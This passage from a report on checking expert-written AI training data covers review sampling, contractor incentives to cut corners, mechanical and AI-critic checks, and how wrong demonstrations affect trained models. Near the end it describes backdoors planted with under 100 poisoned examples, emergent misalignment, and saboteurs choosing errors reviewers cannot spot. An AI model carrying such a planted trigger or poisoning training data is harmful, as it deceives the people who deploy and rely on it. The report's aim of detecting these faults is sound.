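### Fewer reviews, done more thoroughly

In a large batch, the chance of finding a fault depends on the sample size and the detection rate only through f × s. In the example batch, the developer has a 26% chance with either 100 reviews at a detection rate of 0.6 or 200 reviews at a rate of 0.3. The developer should review fewer demonstrations more thoroughly if doubling the time per review more than doubles the detection rate, and should review a larger sample if it less than doubles the rate.

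Assigning two reviewers to each demonstration is usually less likely to detect a fault than having them review different demonstrations. Two reviewers who each independently find 30% of faults will together find 51%, which is less than double. With 200 reviews, pairs checking 100 demonstrations have a 23% chance of finding a fault in the batch, compared with 26% for single reviewers checking 200. Pairs with the same training would do worse because they would tend to miss the same faults.

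The case for thorough review is strongest when a quick review would almost never find the error. Humanity's Last Exam expected a first review to take a few minutes. In that time, a reviewer might notice a badly worded question but would rarely find a wrong step in a long derivation, and reviewing thousands of questions this way would not help much. After the release, students were recruited to solve a sample of the questions in full. This covered far fewer questions, but someone who works out the answer independently may find errors that a quick reading cannot reveal.

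### Measuring the detection rate

All these decisions depend on s, which an ordinary spot check cannot measure. A developer can estimate s using the method of the planted-error experiments, by mixing demonstrations with known faults into the reviewers' normal work. In a related practice, about 9% of the dataset papers with human annotation used control questions to assess annotators or the quality of the task.

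Suppose the developer includes 50 such items and reviewers find the fault in 15. The estimated detection rate is 30%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The upper limit that 300 clean checks place on the fault rate would then be between about 2% and 6%. The developer also needs some demonstrations known to be sound, to measure the false alarm rate, and must remove the faulty ones before training.

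An expert has to confirm that each faulty test item contains the intended fault and that each sound one has no faults. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a real mistake in a supposedly sound item will be counted as raising a false alarm. This checking takes time from the same scarce specialists the developer is trying to use sparingly.

The faults must also resemble the ones the developer is worried about. Planted errors can be harder to find than ordinary mistakes, as they were for McAleese and colleagues, so a detection rate based on them could be too low. For errors that nobody on the project knows about, the rate could be far too high. If the people writing the test items all believe that depreciation is linear, they won't include that belief as a fault in any item. Reviewers who share the belief could then get a perfect score and still approve every demonstration that contains it.

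## What expert review costs and what contractors gain by cutting corners

A review costs the reviewer's hourly pay multiplied by the time it takes, and published figures for both vary widely. Mercor claimed on its website in January 2026 that its average was $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026), and later put its average contracted rate at $90. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports an average of $111, which it attributes to Mercor's page for experts, and adds that the chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company the average was about $125. None of these figures comes with an explanation of how it was calculated, so the differences may reflect which contractors Mercor counted as well as changes in pay.

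AI trainers of all kinds average about $31 an hour, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, but some specialists cost much more. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* lists $130 to $180 for internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology, and Dagens PS gives $110 to $250 for physicians in Mercor's network. Lawyers can expect $55 to $150 or more, according to Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers*, with patent and corporate work starting at $100. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report, recruiters offer up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. These rates give developers a strong incentive to have generalists do the checking.

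### The price of checking 10,000 demonstrations

OpenAI's code reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per review, which would cost $92.50 at $111 an hour. At that price, reviewing a batch of 10,000 demonstrations would cost $925,000, and reviewing a 2% sample would cost $18,500. The batch with 50 faults required a 19% sample, or about 1,940 reviews, which would cost roughly $180,000. At Mercor's own figure of $90 an hour, these costs would be 19% lower.

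The developer also pays the intermediary's margin. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts contractors' pay at 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If that share applies to review work, reviewing the whole batch would cost a developer $1.3 million to $1.5 million.

The time each review takes matters even more than the hourly rate. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming scientific peer review, assumes that a reader needs six minutes to get the gist of a paper and two hours to review it fully. Checking every source in a long answer could plausibly take two hours too. Mercor's *Law Expert* job listing offers lawyers $75 to $150 an hour to verify that the cases, statutes and regulations cited in AI-written research are accurate and current. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports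 the argument.

The most thorough way to review an answer is to solve the task again and compare the results, which takes about as long as writing the original answer. Mercor's professional tasks would take an expert 2.7 hours on average. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, average seven hours.

| Kind of review | Time | One demonstration | 200 demonstrations | 1,940 demonstrations | All 10,000 |
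|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read | 6 minutes | $11 | $2,200 | $21,500 | $111,000 |
| Ordinary review | 50 minutes | $92.50 | $18,500 | $179,000 | $925,000 |
| Check of every source | 2 hours | $222 | $44,400 | $431,000 | $2.2 million |
| Fresh solution to a Mercor task | 2.7 hours | $300 | $60,000 | $581,000 | $3.0 million |
| Fresh solution to a GDPval task | 7 hours | $777 | $155,000 | $1.5 million | $7.8 million |

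A fresh solution that takes 2.7 hours costs 3.24 times as much as an ordinary review. If the ordinary review catches 30% of faults, the fresh solution would have to catch 97% to find as many faults per dollar, while a six-minute read would have to catch only 3.6%. On price alone, quick reading looks like good value, except for faults that a quick reader would almost never notice.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* combines the two kinds of review. Readers sort papers by their gist, and only the finalists get three full reviews, which cuts expert time per submission from six hours to 3.4. For about $204,000, a developer could similarly have someone read all 10,000 demonstrations for six minutes each and give the most doubtful 1,000 an ordinary review. But the developer would be screening for bad answers rather than for good papers, as a journal does, so a subtly wrong answer that reads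 well would be among the 9,000 that got no further review.

### How much review published datasets receive

Makers of public test sets often review each item several times. All 1,320 GDPval tasks had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. At 50 minutes per review and $111 an hour, five reviews would cost about $460 a task, or $4.6 million for a batch of 10,000. When grading, experts took over an hour on average to compare pieces of work produced for the same task. Patwardhan and colleagues call the evaluation expensive to build and run.

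Having reviewers solve tasks from scratch can be affordable when the tasks are short. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) describes 161 questions about scientific images, such as photographs of gels and maps of DNA. A second expert, and often a third, answered each question without seeing the original answer. Each attempt took an average of 16 minutes, including a written justification, and would cost about $30 at $111 an hour. That is less than a third of the price of an ordinary code review. The researchers kept a question only if the independent answers agreed with the original or the experts reached a consensus afterwards.

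GPQA used a similar method, in which two other specialists and three non-experts attempted each question. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 for each. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that a median of two physicians per case judged whether answers met such criteria.

Reviewers spend less time on each item as datasets grow. *FinExam-10K* (2026) covers two professional finance qualifications and has 10,198 items, about as many as the batch in the example. Its reviewers were one of the dataset's authors and three outsiders, who were paid at least their local minimum wage. The author, a doctoral student who had worked in a bank and passed the first level of one of the qualifications, went through every item in a second pass. At 50 minutes an item, that would take about 8,500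 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, so the typical check must have been far shorter. Exam questions usually take less time to check than long demonstrations, but the hours required explain why large datasets rarely get a review that is both complete and thorough.

### When there are too few reviewers

AI companies can't always find a second expert, even when they can afford one. Foody told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in describing demand as strong, but if he is even roughly right, reviewing takes experts away from writing. Spending 50 minutes reviewing each of 10,000 demonstrations would take about 8,300 hours, or 69 specialists working 20 hours a week for six weeks. In the same time, they could do about 3,100 tasks of 2.7 hours each.

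The shortage is worst in narrow fields. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) drew on 49 experts from 12 industries, with as few as two qualified annotators in a field. If one of two people writes an answer, only the other can review it, and nobody is left to settle a disagreement. *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of office work, did better with 71 experts for eight professional fields. In nearly 99% of its recorded assessments, the reviewer was familiar or very familiar with the work. Even so, 12 of its 406 final tasks had a language model's review but no human annotation attached.

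Reviewers often write questions or tasks too. Lau and colleagues' 31 contributors both created and reviewed questions within their own fields. For *Finch* (2025), a test of finance and accounting work, four of the five annotators wrote tasks and also reviewed other people's part-time, while the fifth only reviewed. Only two of the five had a background in finance as well as computer science. Two people other than the writer typically reviewed each task. About 40% of the tasks needed at least one revision, and the whole process took more than 700 expert hours.

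Using writers as reviewers helps because they know the material and the brief. But two colleagues who take turns reviewing each other have a reason to be lenient, and they may also share misconceptions. No study of expert data work has measured that leniency. There is better evidence that people are too generous to their own work. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically gave critiques they had written themselves higher scores than independent raters did. In their evaluation, they made sure that nobody rated their own critique, but a project with only one specialist in a field can't do that.

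### Services that buyers cannot judge

An expert's answer is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer often can't judge its quality even after buying it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with the example of removing an appendix. A patient who recovers may never know whether the appendix was diseased. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on 10,000 demonstrations may never know whether the expert who wrote a particular one checked the dose it gives.

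In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways of cheating in markets for expert services. Sellers can provide more than the buyer needs, provide less, or charge for something they did not provide. A contractor who submits unchecked chatbot output as an expert's considered answer provides less than the buyer needs, and one who bills for idle hours overcharges. In their model, sellers behave honestly under certain market conditions if they are liable for inadequate work or if the buyer can verify what they supplied. Both safeguards are weak for buyers of training data. A log can show that a contractor spent three hours on a task but not what the contractor thought about, and a developer can seldom trace a trained model's mistake to one person's answer.

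*Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020) describes a field experiment on how professionals behave when customers can't check their advice. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that money played a part, although some may have sincerely read the X-ray differently.

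Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods*, took computers with a known fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 when the customer didn't mention insurance. It was more than 80% higher when the customer said an insurer would pay, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and billed for more time than they worked. The fault was the same in both conditions, so an honest difference of opinion is a much less likely explanation for the higher bills.

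Neither rate can be carried over to data work. Dentists and repairers decide what the customer needs and profit by selling more of it, whereas a data contractor follows a brief and would gain by doing less. The experiments show that a substantial minority of qualified people may exploit a customer's ignorance for profit, though nearly three-quarters of the dentists turned down an easy chance to sell an unnecessary treatment.

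### When a penalty outweighs the gain

Suppose a contractor can cut a corner that saves effort worth g, and loses L if the company finds out. With a fraction f of demonstrations reviewed and a detection rate of s, the expected loss is f × s × L. A contractor who cares only about money will do the work properly if

f·s·L > g, or L > g / (f·s).

If reviewers check 2% of the work and have a 30% chance of detecting a shortcut in what they check, a contractor who cuts corners has a 0.6% chance of being caught. The loss from being caught would have to be about 167 times the gain to outweigh it on average. If the contractor saves two hours and values them at $111 each, the gain is $222 and the loss would have to exceed $37,000.

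Few contractors have that much at stake. Mercor's *Medical Expert* advertises a six-week project of at least 20 hours a week. Someone dismissed at the start would lose 120 hours' pay, and 0.6% of 120 hours is 43 minutes, so the threat of losing the whole project would deter only shortcuts that save less than 43 minutes. The threat would be even weaker for someone with other work available. According to Dagens PS, one doctor told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly rate matched his pay as a physician. A doctor in that position could replace the lost hours more easily than the laid-off journalist Mint describes.

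The condition also assumes that every shortcut produces an error. Much unchecked chatbot output is correct, and a reviewer who looks only for errors won't object to it. If one shortcut in five produces an error, the chance of discovery falls to 0.12%, and the loss has to be about 833 times the gain for the condition to hold.

A contractor who cuts corners repeatedly is more likely to be caught but also saves more. If they leave an error in each of 40 demonstrations, there is about a 21% chance that a reviewer finds at least one. The shortcuts save 40 × $222, or $8,880, so a single penalty would have to be about $41,500 to cancel the gain on average.

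The company could review more work instead of imposing harsher penalties. If a contractor stood to lose 120 hours' pay ($13,320) and gain $222 from a shortcut, the company would have to review 5.6% of the demonstrations instead of 2% to deter it, at a cost of about $51,000 for the batch. If only one shortcut in five leaves an error, it would have to review 28%, which costs about $257,000. Monitoring can be cheaper because it can reveal a shortcut even when the answer is right. The chance that Mercor's time-tracking software exposes a shortcut has not been published, but if it were 5%, a loss of about 18 times the gain would be enough to deter one, even if the company reviewed only 2% of the demonstrations.

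### Changing how contractors are paid

How much a contractor gains by cutting corners depends on how the company pays. A contractor paid a fixed fee per task keeps all the time that a shortcut saves. One who bills honestly by the hour gains nothing by finishing early and may lose income, so hourly pay removes much of the temptation. It also creates a temptation to bill for hours not worked, which the tracking software is partly meant to prevent. Target times weaken the advantage of hourly pay. If a manager will remove anyone who takes more than three and a half hours, a contractor can cut corners to keep the job.

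A company could also withhold or reclaim part of the pay when it finds a fault. This deters cutting corners only if the amount is large enough to make up for low odds of detection. In a Trustpilot review reported by Fast Company and repeated by Dagens PS, a worker said a company had closed their account over alleged cheating, which they denied, and left $3,000 unpaid. If the chance of detection is 0.6%, the risk of losing $3,000 offsets a gain of only $18, or about ten minutes' work at $111 an hour. Losing $3,000 could still be a serious blow to someone who had done nothing wrong.

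The prospect of steady future work is a stronger incentive. A contractor who could lose 1,000 hours of future work, and who had no comparable work elsewhere, would have reason to avoid any shortcut that saved less than six hours. Short projects that can end at any time remove this incentive. Reputation might replace it if a poor record followed contractors from one company to the next, but strict secrecy makes such a record hard to build, and a record can include only the faults that someone found. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) found that letting sellers build a reputation had little effect, while making them liable for inadequate service had a large effect.

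Bonuses can reward good work directly. GPQA's question writers earned more when other specialists answered their questions correctly and non-experts did not. This test is harder to pass than a review for plausibility, because the specialists had to work out the answers themselves. But if the writer and the specialists shared a mistaken belief, the bonus would reward the writer for an error.

### The cost of punishing honest mistakes

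Penalties large enough to deter corner-cutting would also fall on careful people. Suppose that 5% of an honest contractor's demonstrations contain a careless error, that reviewers catch 30% of these errors, and that they wrongly object to 5% of sound demonstrations. With a 2% sample, the chance that any one demonstration leads to an objection is

0.02 × (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.125%.

An honest contractor who writes 40 demonstrations has about a 5% chance of drawing an objection. If the company treated every objection as misconduct, about 12 of 250 honest contractors would pay the penalty, three-quarters of them for correct work. With a penalty of $37,000, the average cost would be about $46 for each demonstration an honest contractor wrote. Experts who understood this would ask for higher pay, avoid difficult tasks or leave.

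The risk to honest contractors also weakens the deterrent. The chance of a penalty is 0.125% for honest work and 0.6% for a demonstration with an error in it, so the shortcut adds only 0.475 percentage points of risk. The loss from a penalty therefore has to be about 211 times the gain from the shortcut to deter it, instead of the 167 times that would be enough if honest work were never penalized.

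A company can reduce the harm by asking a second expert to confirm each objection. Under these assumptions, a sample of 200 would produce about 12 or 13 objections, and spending another 50 minutes on each would cost less than $1,200. The second opinion may not settle the matter, though. Physicians judging HealthBench answers disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts comparing professional work agreed only 71% of the time. Comparing finished work is partly a matter of taste, but a contractor's livelihood shouldn't depend on one expert's reading when qualified people differ this often. It would be fairer to return a first error for correction and reserve dismissal for evidence such as a log or a chatbot's text pasted into an answer, although this would deter less.

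None of these measures is likely to stop someone who wants the error in the data. A saboteur gains from the effect on the model or from a payment by someone else, and withholding a few hours' wages does little to offset either. Once the developer has accepted the work, a saboteur may not mind being dismissed. The saboteur can also choose an error that the available reviewers cannot recognise, in which case s is zero and so is the expected loss, however large the penalty in the contract.

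## What machine checks can and cannot verify

A mechanical check may catch an error that no reviewer on a project can recognise, and running it on a whole batch costs far less than hiring an expert. Its usefulness depends on how much of each demonstration it covers. A proof checker covers every step of a formal proof, but no program can verify the main conclusion of most medical and legal advice.

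### Proofs, tests and citations

Formal mathematics has the strictest check. The writer states a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A proof that passes is valid, barring a bug in the checker. But the checker can't confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the question in the prompt, so a person has to judge that.

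A small difference in convention can make a formal statement mean something its writer did not intend. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5 if the writer has declared the numbers as natural numbers. With integers, the answer is 3 and no such proof exists. The problem is easy to spot in a line this short, but easy to overlook when the subtraction is inside a page of definitions. A writer can also assume something impossible, such as an even prime greater than 2, and then prove anything about it.

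Running code against tests is a weaker check because it covers only the tested inputs, which is how the "/safedir" function could pass. It also doesn't check the written explanation. Even on a tested input, the result can depend on the interpreter, the software that runs the code. Recchia and colleagues removed two programming problems from their collection for this reason.

Software can run a similar check on laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments, when machines carry out some of the steps. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns protocols into commands for laboratory equipment, compares each command with the device's limits and, where possible, runs it in a simulator. One of the paper's example defects changes an incubation temperature from 37°C to 4°C. One incubator in the system accepts temperatures from 4°C to 50°C, so the faulty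 command would pass that incubator's temperature check. Li and colleagues warn that valid code can faithfully carry out a scientifically invalid experiment.

A program can check a citation by looking up the case or paper, confirming its name and date, and matching any quotation against the original text. It can't determine whether the source supports the argument. For example, a quotation from a dissenting judge would match the published text even though the court decided the opposite.

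In medicine, a program can recalculate a dose from the patient's weight and look up whether two drugs interact, but it can't determine whether the patient should take either drug. Legal software can count the days to a deadline once a lawyer has decided which rule applies.

| Field | Mechanical check | What it covers | What it leaves to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | proof checker | every step of a formal proof | whether the formal theorem matches the question |
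| Programming | running tests | behaviour on the tested inputs | other inputs and the explanation |
| Finance | recalculating a spreadsheet | arithmetic | assumptions and choice of formula |
| Laboratory science | device limits and simulation | whether the equipment can carry out the steps | whether the experiment makes sense |
| Law | looking up citations | that a source exists and contains the quoted words | what the source means and whether the rule applies |
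| Medicine | dose calculators and interaction lists | arithmetic and listed risks | diagnosis and choice of treatment |

The finance check would not have caught the error in the banker's task, because recalculating a formula that left out the managers' 5% would give the same wrong carry.

### AI critics on errors that experts had identified

An AI critic can comment on the parts of a demonstration that mechanical checks leave out, but its comments can be wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave five language models the kinds of answers that their human reviewers had judged, and asked each model to classify them as correct or flawed and describe any errors. The models came out between late 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably do better.

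The table shows two of the stronger models. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate. Inserted errors are those somebody asked for, while natural errors arose in a model's own writing.

| Material | Errors | o3-mini (OpenAI) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short competition programs | inserted | 98% / 3% | 93% / 19% | 98% / 1% |
| University-level problems | inserted | 99% / 23% | 95% / 32% | not tested |
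| GPQA science problems | inserted | 96% / 45% | 92% / 42% | not tested |
| Complete medical answers | natural | 78% / 0% | 79% / 5% | 44% / 8% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | natural | 48% / 8% | 86% / 8% | 82% / 4% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | natural | 85% / 6% | 83% / 11% | 90% / 9% |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | natural | 90% / 33% | 92% / 30% | 87% / 1% |

Both models did much better than a single clinician on the medical answers. o3-mini raised no false alarms on these answers, but the test included only 62 correct ones, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

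The GPQA problems are the closest to deliberate deception by an expert. Specialists had revised 165 of the 198 flawed drafts to fool non-experts. o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed solutions that the team kept, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones. This may be partly because the prompt urged models to look for subtle errors.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors. By one estimate, between 74% and 100% of the reference answers in this part of GPQA are correct, although Recchia and colleagues think the lower figure is too pessimistic. Even if 26% of the supposedly correct solutions were wrong and o3-mini rejected all of them, it would still have rejected a quarter of the correct ones.

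False alarms on this scale are expensive. In the earlier batch of 10,000 demonstrations with 50 faults, a critic with o3-mini's rates on short programs would flag about 400 demonstrations, and having experts review each one for 50 minutes would cost about $37,000. A critic with o3-mini's rates on the GPQA problems would flag nearly 4,500, and reviewing them would cost about $414,000.

In Lojban, an invented language with few speakers, the models found about as many of the flawed sentences as an expert did, but they also flagged about 30% of the sound ones, compared with the expert's 1%. Lojban may resemble a narrow specialism, where a model has read little and a buyer has few experts to tell real errors from false alarms.

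Rejecting a flawed answer is also easier than explaining what is wrong with it. On the GPQA problems, o3-mini's explanation matched the recorded first error in only 62% of cases. When a programming explanation reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, the best model matched the recorded fault 24% of the time, and the human programmers did so 26% of the time. Another Claude model judged whether the explanations matched, and it might have favoured Claude's way of describing errors. This possible bias matters most for law, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 82% of the recorded faults and o3-mini matched 46%.

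All these errors began in text that a language model wrote or altered, so the rates may not hold for the careless errors that human contractors make.

### Faulty laboratory protocols

Li and colleagues tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on 2,000 biology protocols with one inserted defect each. They deleted a necessary step, changed a reagent or setting, made two steps inconsistent, or replaced an exact instruction with a vague one. Each model had to name the type of defect and repair the protocol. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the repairs, although Gemini was also being tested. Specialists who rescored 30% of the responses gave similar scores on average.

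Claude Opus 5 named the right type of defect 65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four types. Its repairs scored 45 out of 100. When the defect was a deleted step, it named the type 78% of the time but its repairs scored only 39, so it could often tell that a step was missing without supplying the right one.

The vague instructions had the lowest repair score, 25. If a protocol says to add "an appropriate amount of buffer", the rest of the text may not show that the original amount was 500 microlitres. A careful critic would ask the writer instead of guessing, and might get a low score for doing so.

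LabCompiler uses a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a loop that proposes a repair, checks it and tries again. In a smaller comparison, the loop raised the repair score by about 10 points for inconsistent steps but by less than two for deleted ones. Rereading the protocol can reveal an inconsistency, but restoring a missing step requires knowledge of the experiment.

The team also collected 259 protocols with natural errors from teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. LabCompiler identified the right type of error in 54% of them, compared with 67% of the protocols with inserted defects. After it had stored advice from 400 corrected examples, both rates were about 77%. The experts kept only protocols with one clear main defect, so the natural set leaves out the cases on which they might have disagreed.

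These percentages are not detection rates, because a model could notice a defect but put it in the wrong category. Every test protocol was faulty, so the tests could not measure a false alarm rate either. A buyer would need to know how often LabCompiler changes a protocol that was already correct.

### Screening for unusual answers

Statistical screening looks for suspicious patterns instead of judging an answer's content. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, tried it on three sets of prompts and answers for training models to follow instructions. Their best method used the probabilities that appear in the loss formula for supervised fine-tuning. For an answer with L tokens, the score is

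−(1/L) Σₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the passes through the training data. A higher score means that the model found the answer less predictable, which may be because the answer is wrong.

They measured the results by average precision, which is 100% if every faulty item ranks above every sound one. A random ranking scores roughly the percentage of items that are faulty. With inserted errors, such as empty or swapped answers, the method reached 84%, compared with 50% by chance. With natural errors, it reached 48% in one dataset and 55% in another, compared with 35% and 45% by chance. These figures come from the model size that worked best for each dataset, and a developer screening new data wouldn't know in advance which size that was.

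Expert demonstrations would be harder to screen because they are longer. Average answer length in the three datasets ranged from six to 44 words. In a 500-token answer, a wrong dose that reduced one token's probability from 0.8 to 0.01 would lower the average token probability by less than 0.002. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried ranking answers by their least probable token, but correct answers contain improbable names and numbers too, and the method did little better than chance on the inserted errors.

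Land and Bikel took a different approach, using the answers of many models to the same question. Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the reference answer as

c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, a controls how sharply the probability changes with ability, and c and d are the probabilities for the weakest and strongest models, respectively. For a sound question, d should be near 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve to the models' answers once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and they flag the question if 0 fits better. In that case, stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the reference answer.

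GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions on the resulting list as having wrong reference answers, leaving aside those it treated as matters of opinion. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer did nearly as well, at 91.5%. The method behind the list needs many models, however. When Land and Bikel reduced the panel from 114 models to seven, accuracy among the top 100 questions fell from 98% to 71%.

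The method can't distinguish a wrong reference answer from a mistake that strong models share, because in both cases the models give the same answer and it differs from the reference. It would also miss an error that the writer and the strong models both make.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) proposes a test that needs only three small models. The test replaces the options marked incorrect in a multiple-choice question with the names of cities, which should make the reference answer obvious. Questions that the models still get wrong go to a human reviewer. The test can expose a garbled question or an absurd reference answer, but a plausible wrong answer is likely to pass. Suppose the reference answer to the depreciation problem is $800 and the correct answer, $810, is among the other options. The test would replace $810 with a city, and a model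 choosing between $800 and three cities would pick $800.

Both methods were built for questions with a fixed set of options. They could test at most the final answer of a demonstration, and only if a developer could turn that answer into such a question.

### When critics and writers make the same mistakes

An AI critic will not flag an error that it classifies as correct. Recchia and colleagues selected their flawed programs because GPT-4 had overlooked the bugs, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, found only 58% of them, the lowest rate of the five models. GPT-4o could share GPT-4's blind spots, but it may simply have been less likely to flag errors of any kind. It found fewer errors than the Claude models in every dataset, and o3-mini, which also comes from OpenAI, found 98% of the bugs.

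Confident false alarms create the opposite risk, because an expert may accept one, as OpenAI's trainers sometimes did. Neither Recchia's team nor Li's measured how often people change a right answer because of a critic. At o3-mini's GPQA rates, the batch of 10,000 would produce about 4,400 false alarms. If experts wrongly changed one in ten of those answers, they would add about 440 errors while trying to remove 50.

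Developers commission demonstrations where their models are weak, so AI critics are probably weak there too. The Yale physics audit shows that this weakness can be temporary. Contributors wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam to defeat the leading models of the time, yet reviewers later blamed most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the question or the reference answer. A developer can therefore find errors by rechecking old demonstrations with a newer model, but may already have trained another model on them.

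The physics result doesn't hold in every field. In the test on Islamic scholarship, experts judged most of the flagged questions to be sound. Agreement with a strong model also doesn't show that an answer is right, since GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference answers to many faulty physics questions.

### Finding the source of an error

A digital signature can record which account submitted a demonstration. Software computes a hash of the text and signs it with a secret key linked to the contractor's account. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which account signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. A valid signature doesn't show that the answer is correct or that the contractor wrote it rather than pasting it from a chatbot.

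Signed records are more useful once somebody has found an error, because the developer can then locate the contractor's other work, as the Linux maintainers did with contributions from the University of Minnesota. The records also have to cover later changes to the material. If a reviewer corrects an answer, the original signature no longer matches, so the reviewer has to sign the new version. If a developer uses a demonstration to generate synthetic ones, the developer must record which original each synthetic demonstration came from.

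Tracing works in the other direction, from a mistake in the trained model back to the training data, so it can begin only after somebody has noticed the mistake. The easiest method is to search the training data for the wrong claim. This can work when a model repeats what it was trained on, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that errors in their datasets sometimes passed directly into the trained models. Searching is less useful when the model has learned a general pattern, such as treating depreciation as linear, from examples with different figures.

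A more direct test is to remove a demonstration, train the model again and see whether the mistake disappears. Testing 10,000 demonstrations one at a time would take 10,000 training runs. If only one demonstration were responsible, the developer could find it in about 14 runs by repeatedly removing half of the remaining candidates. But if two demonstrations could each cause the mistake on their own and fell into different halves, removing either half would leave the mistake in place.

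Influence methods estimate the effect of a demonstration without retraining the model. They calculate how training on the demonstration would change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and whether that change would make the mistaken answer more likely. For large models, the calculation requires approximations. A correct demonstration on the same subject can also score highly because it uses similar words, so an expert has to read the top-ranked demonstrations and decide which are wrong. If the model learned the mistake from its original training text, none of the demonstrations will be the source.

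Known errors can also offer a clue about what a model trained on. Land and Bikel measured how often reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with reference answers that their method had flagged as wrong. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on those questions, or on other data labelled in the same way. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because its makers had not released the training data.

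## What wrong demonstrations do to a trained model

A false rule about depreciation does harm only if it changes what the trained model tells people. The simplest result is a wrong answer on the same subject, such as a valuation of $800 that should be $810. Researchers have also produced two stranger effects, backdoors and emergent misalignment. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after training on wrong or harmful answers in one narrow field, as when a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice recommends robbing a bank.

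These effects require very different amounts of bad data. In one series of experiments, emergent misalignment appeared when 1,500 of 6,000 health answers were wrong. In another, fewer than 100 examples installed a backdoor, even when mixed with 100,000 others.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Suppose 100 demonstrations work through the two-year depreciation problem, and only 40 give the right answer, $810. If the other 60 each give a different wrong answer, $810 is by far the most common answer, and a model that has learned the frequencies will rank it first. If all 60 treat depreciation as linear, the model will rank $800 first. The two sets are equally inaccurate, but the linear mistakes also follow a rule that the model can apply to other assets and rates.

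A low overall error rate gives little protection against this. A set of 10,000 demonstrations could be 99.9% accurate while all ten of its depreciation examples are wrong.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct answers when right and wrong ones are equally common. Small models learned from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic and algebra, each of which appeared once with a correct derivation and once with a faulty one. The measure was

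share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer and the sum covers every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced. A model that simply copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) scored 59%, and the three smaller ones showed no preference for correct answers. When a single false rule produced all the errors in each type of problem, no model preferred the correct answers. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, falling below 50% because the false answers were slightly shorter, and shorter text is more probable.

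A preference of nine points is modest. Krestnikov withdrew stronger evidence from an earlier version after finding that the usual test, which compares the right answer with a single wrong one, overstated the preference three- to fourfold. Consistent errors don't always remove the preference, since the models still favoured the correct answer over one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication. But in larger models, of up to three billion parameters, the share favouring the correct answer fell from about 55% to 43% when the wrong answers followed a learnable pattern.

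These models had no training before they were trained on the contradictory answers. A commercial model has already been trained on a lot of text about depreciation when fine-tuning begins, so it may take more false examples to change its answer. That earlier text may also contain the same misconception many times.

### Reasoning that ends in the wrong place

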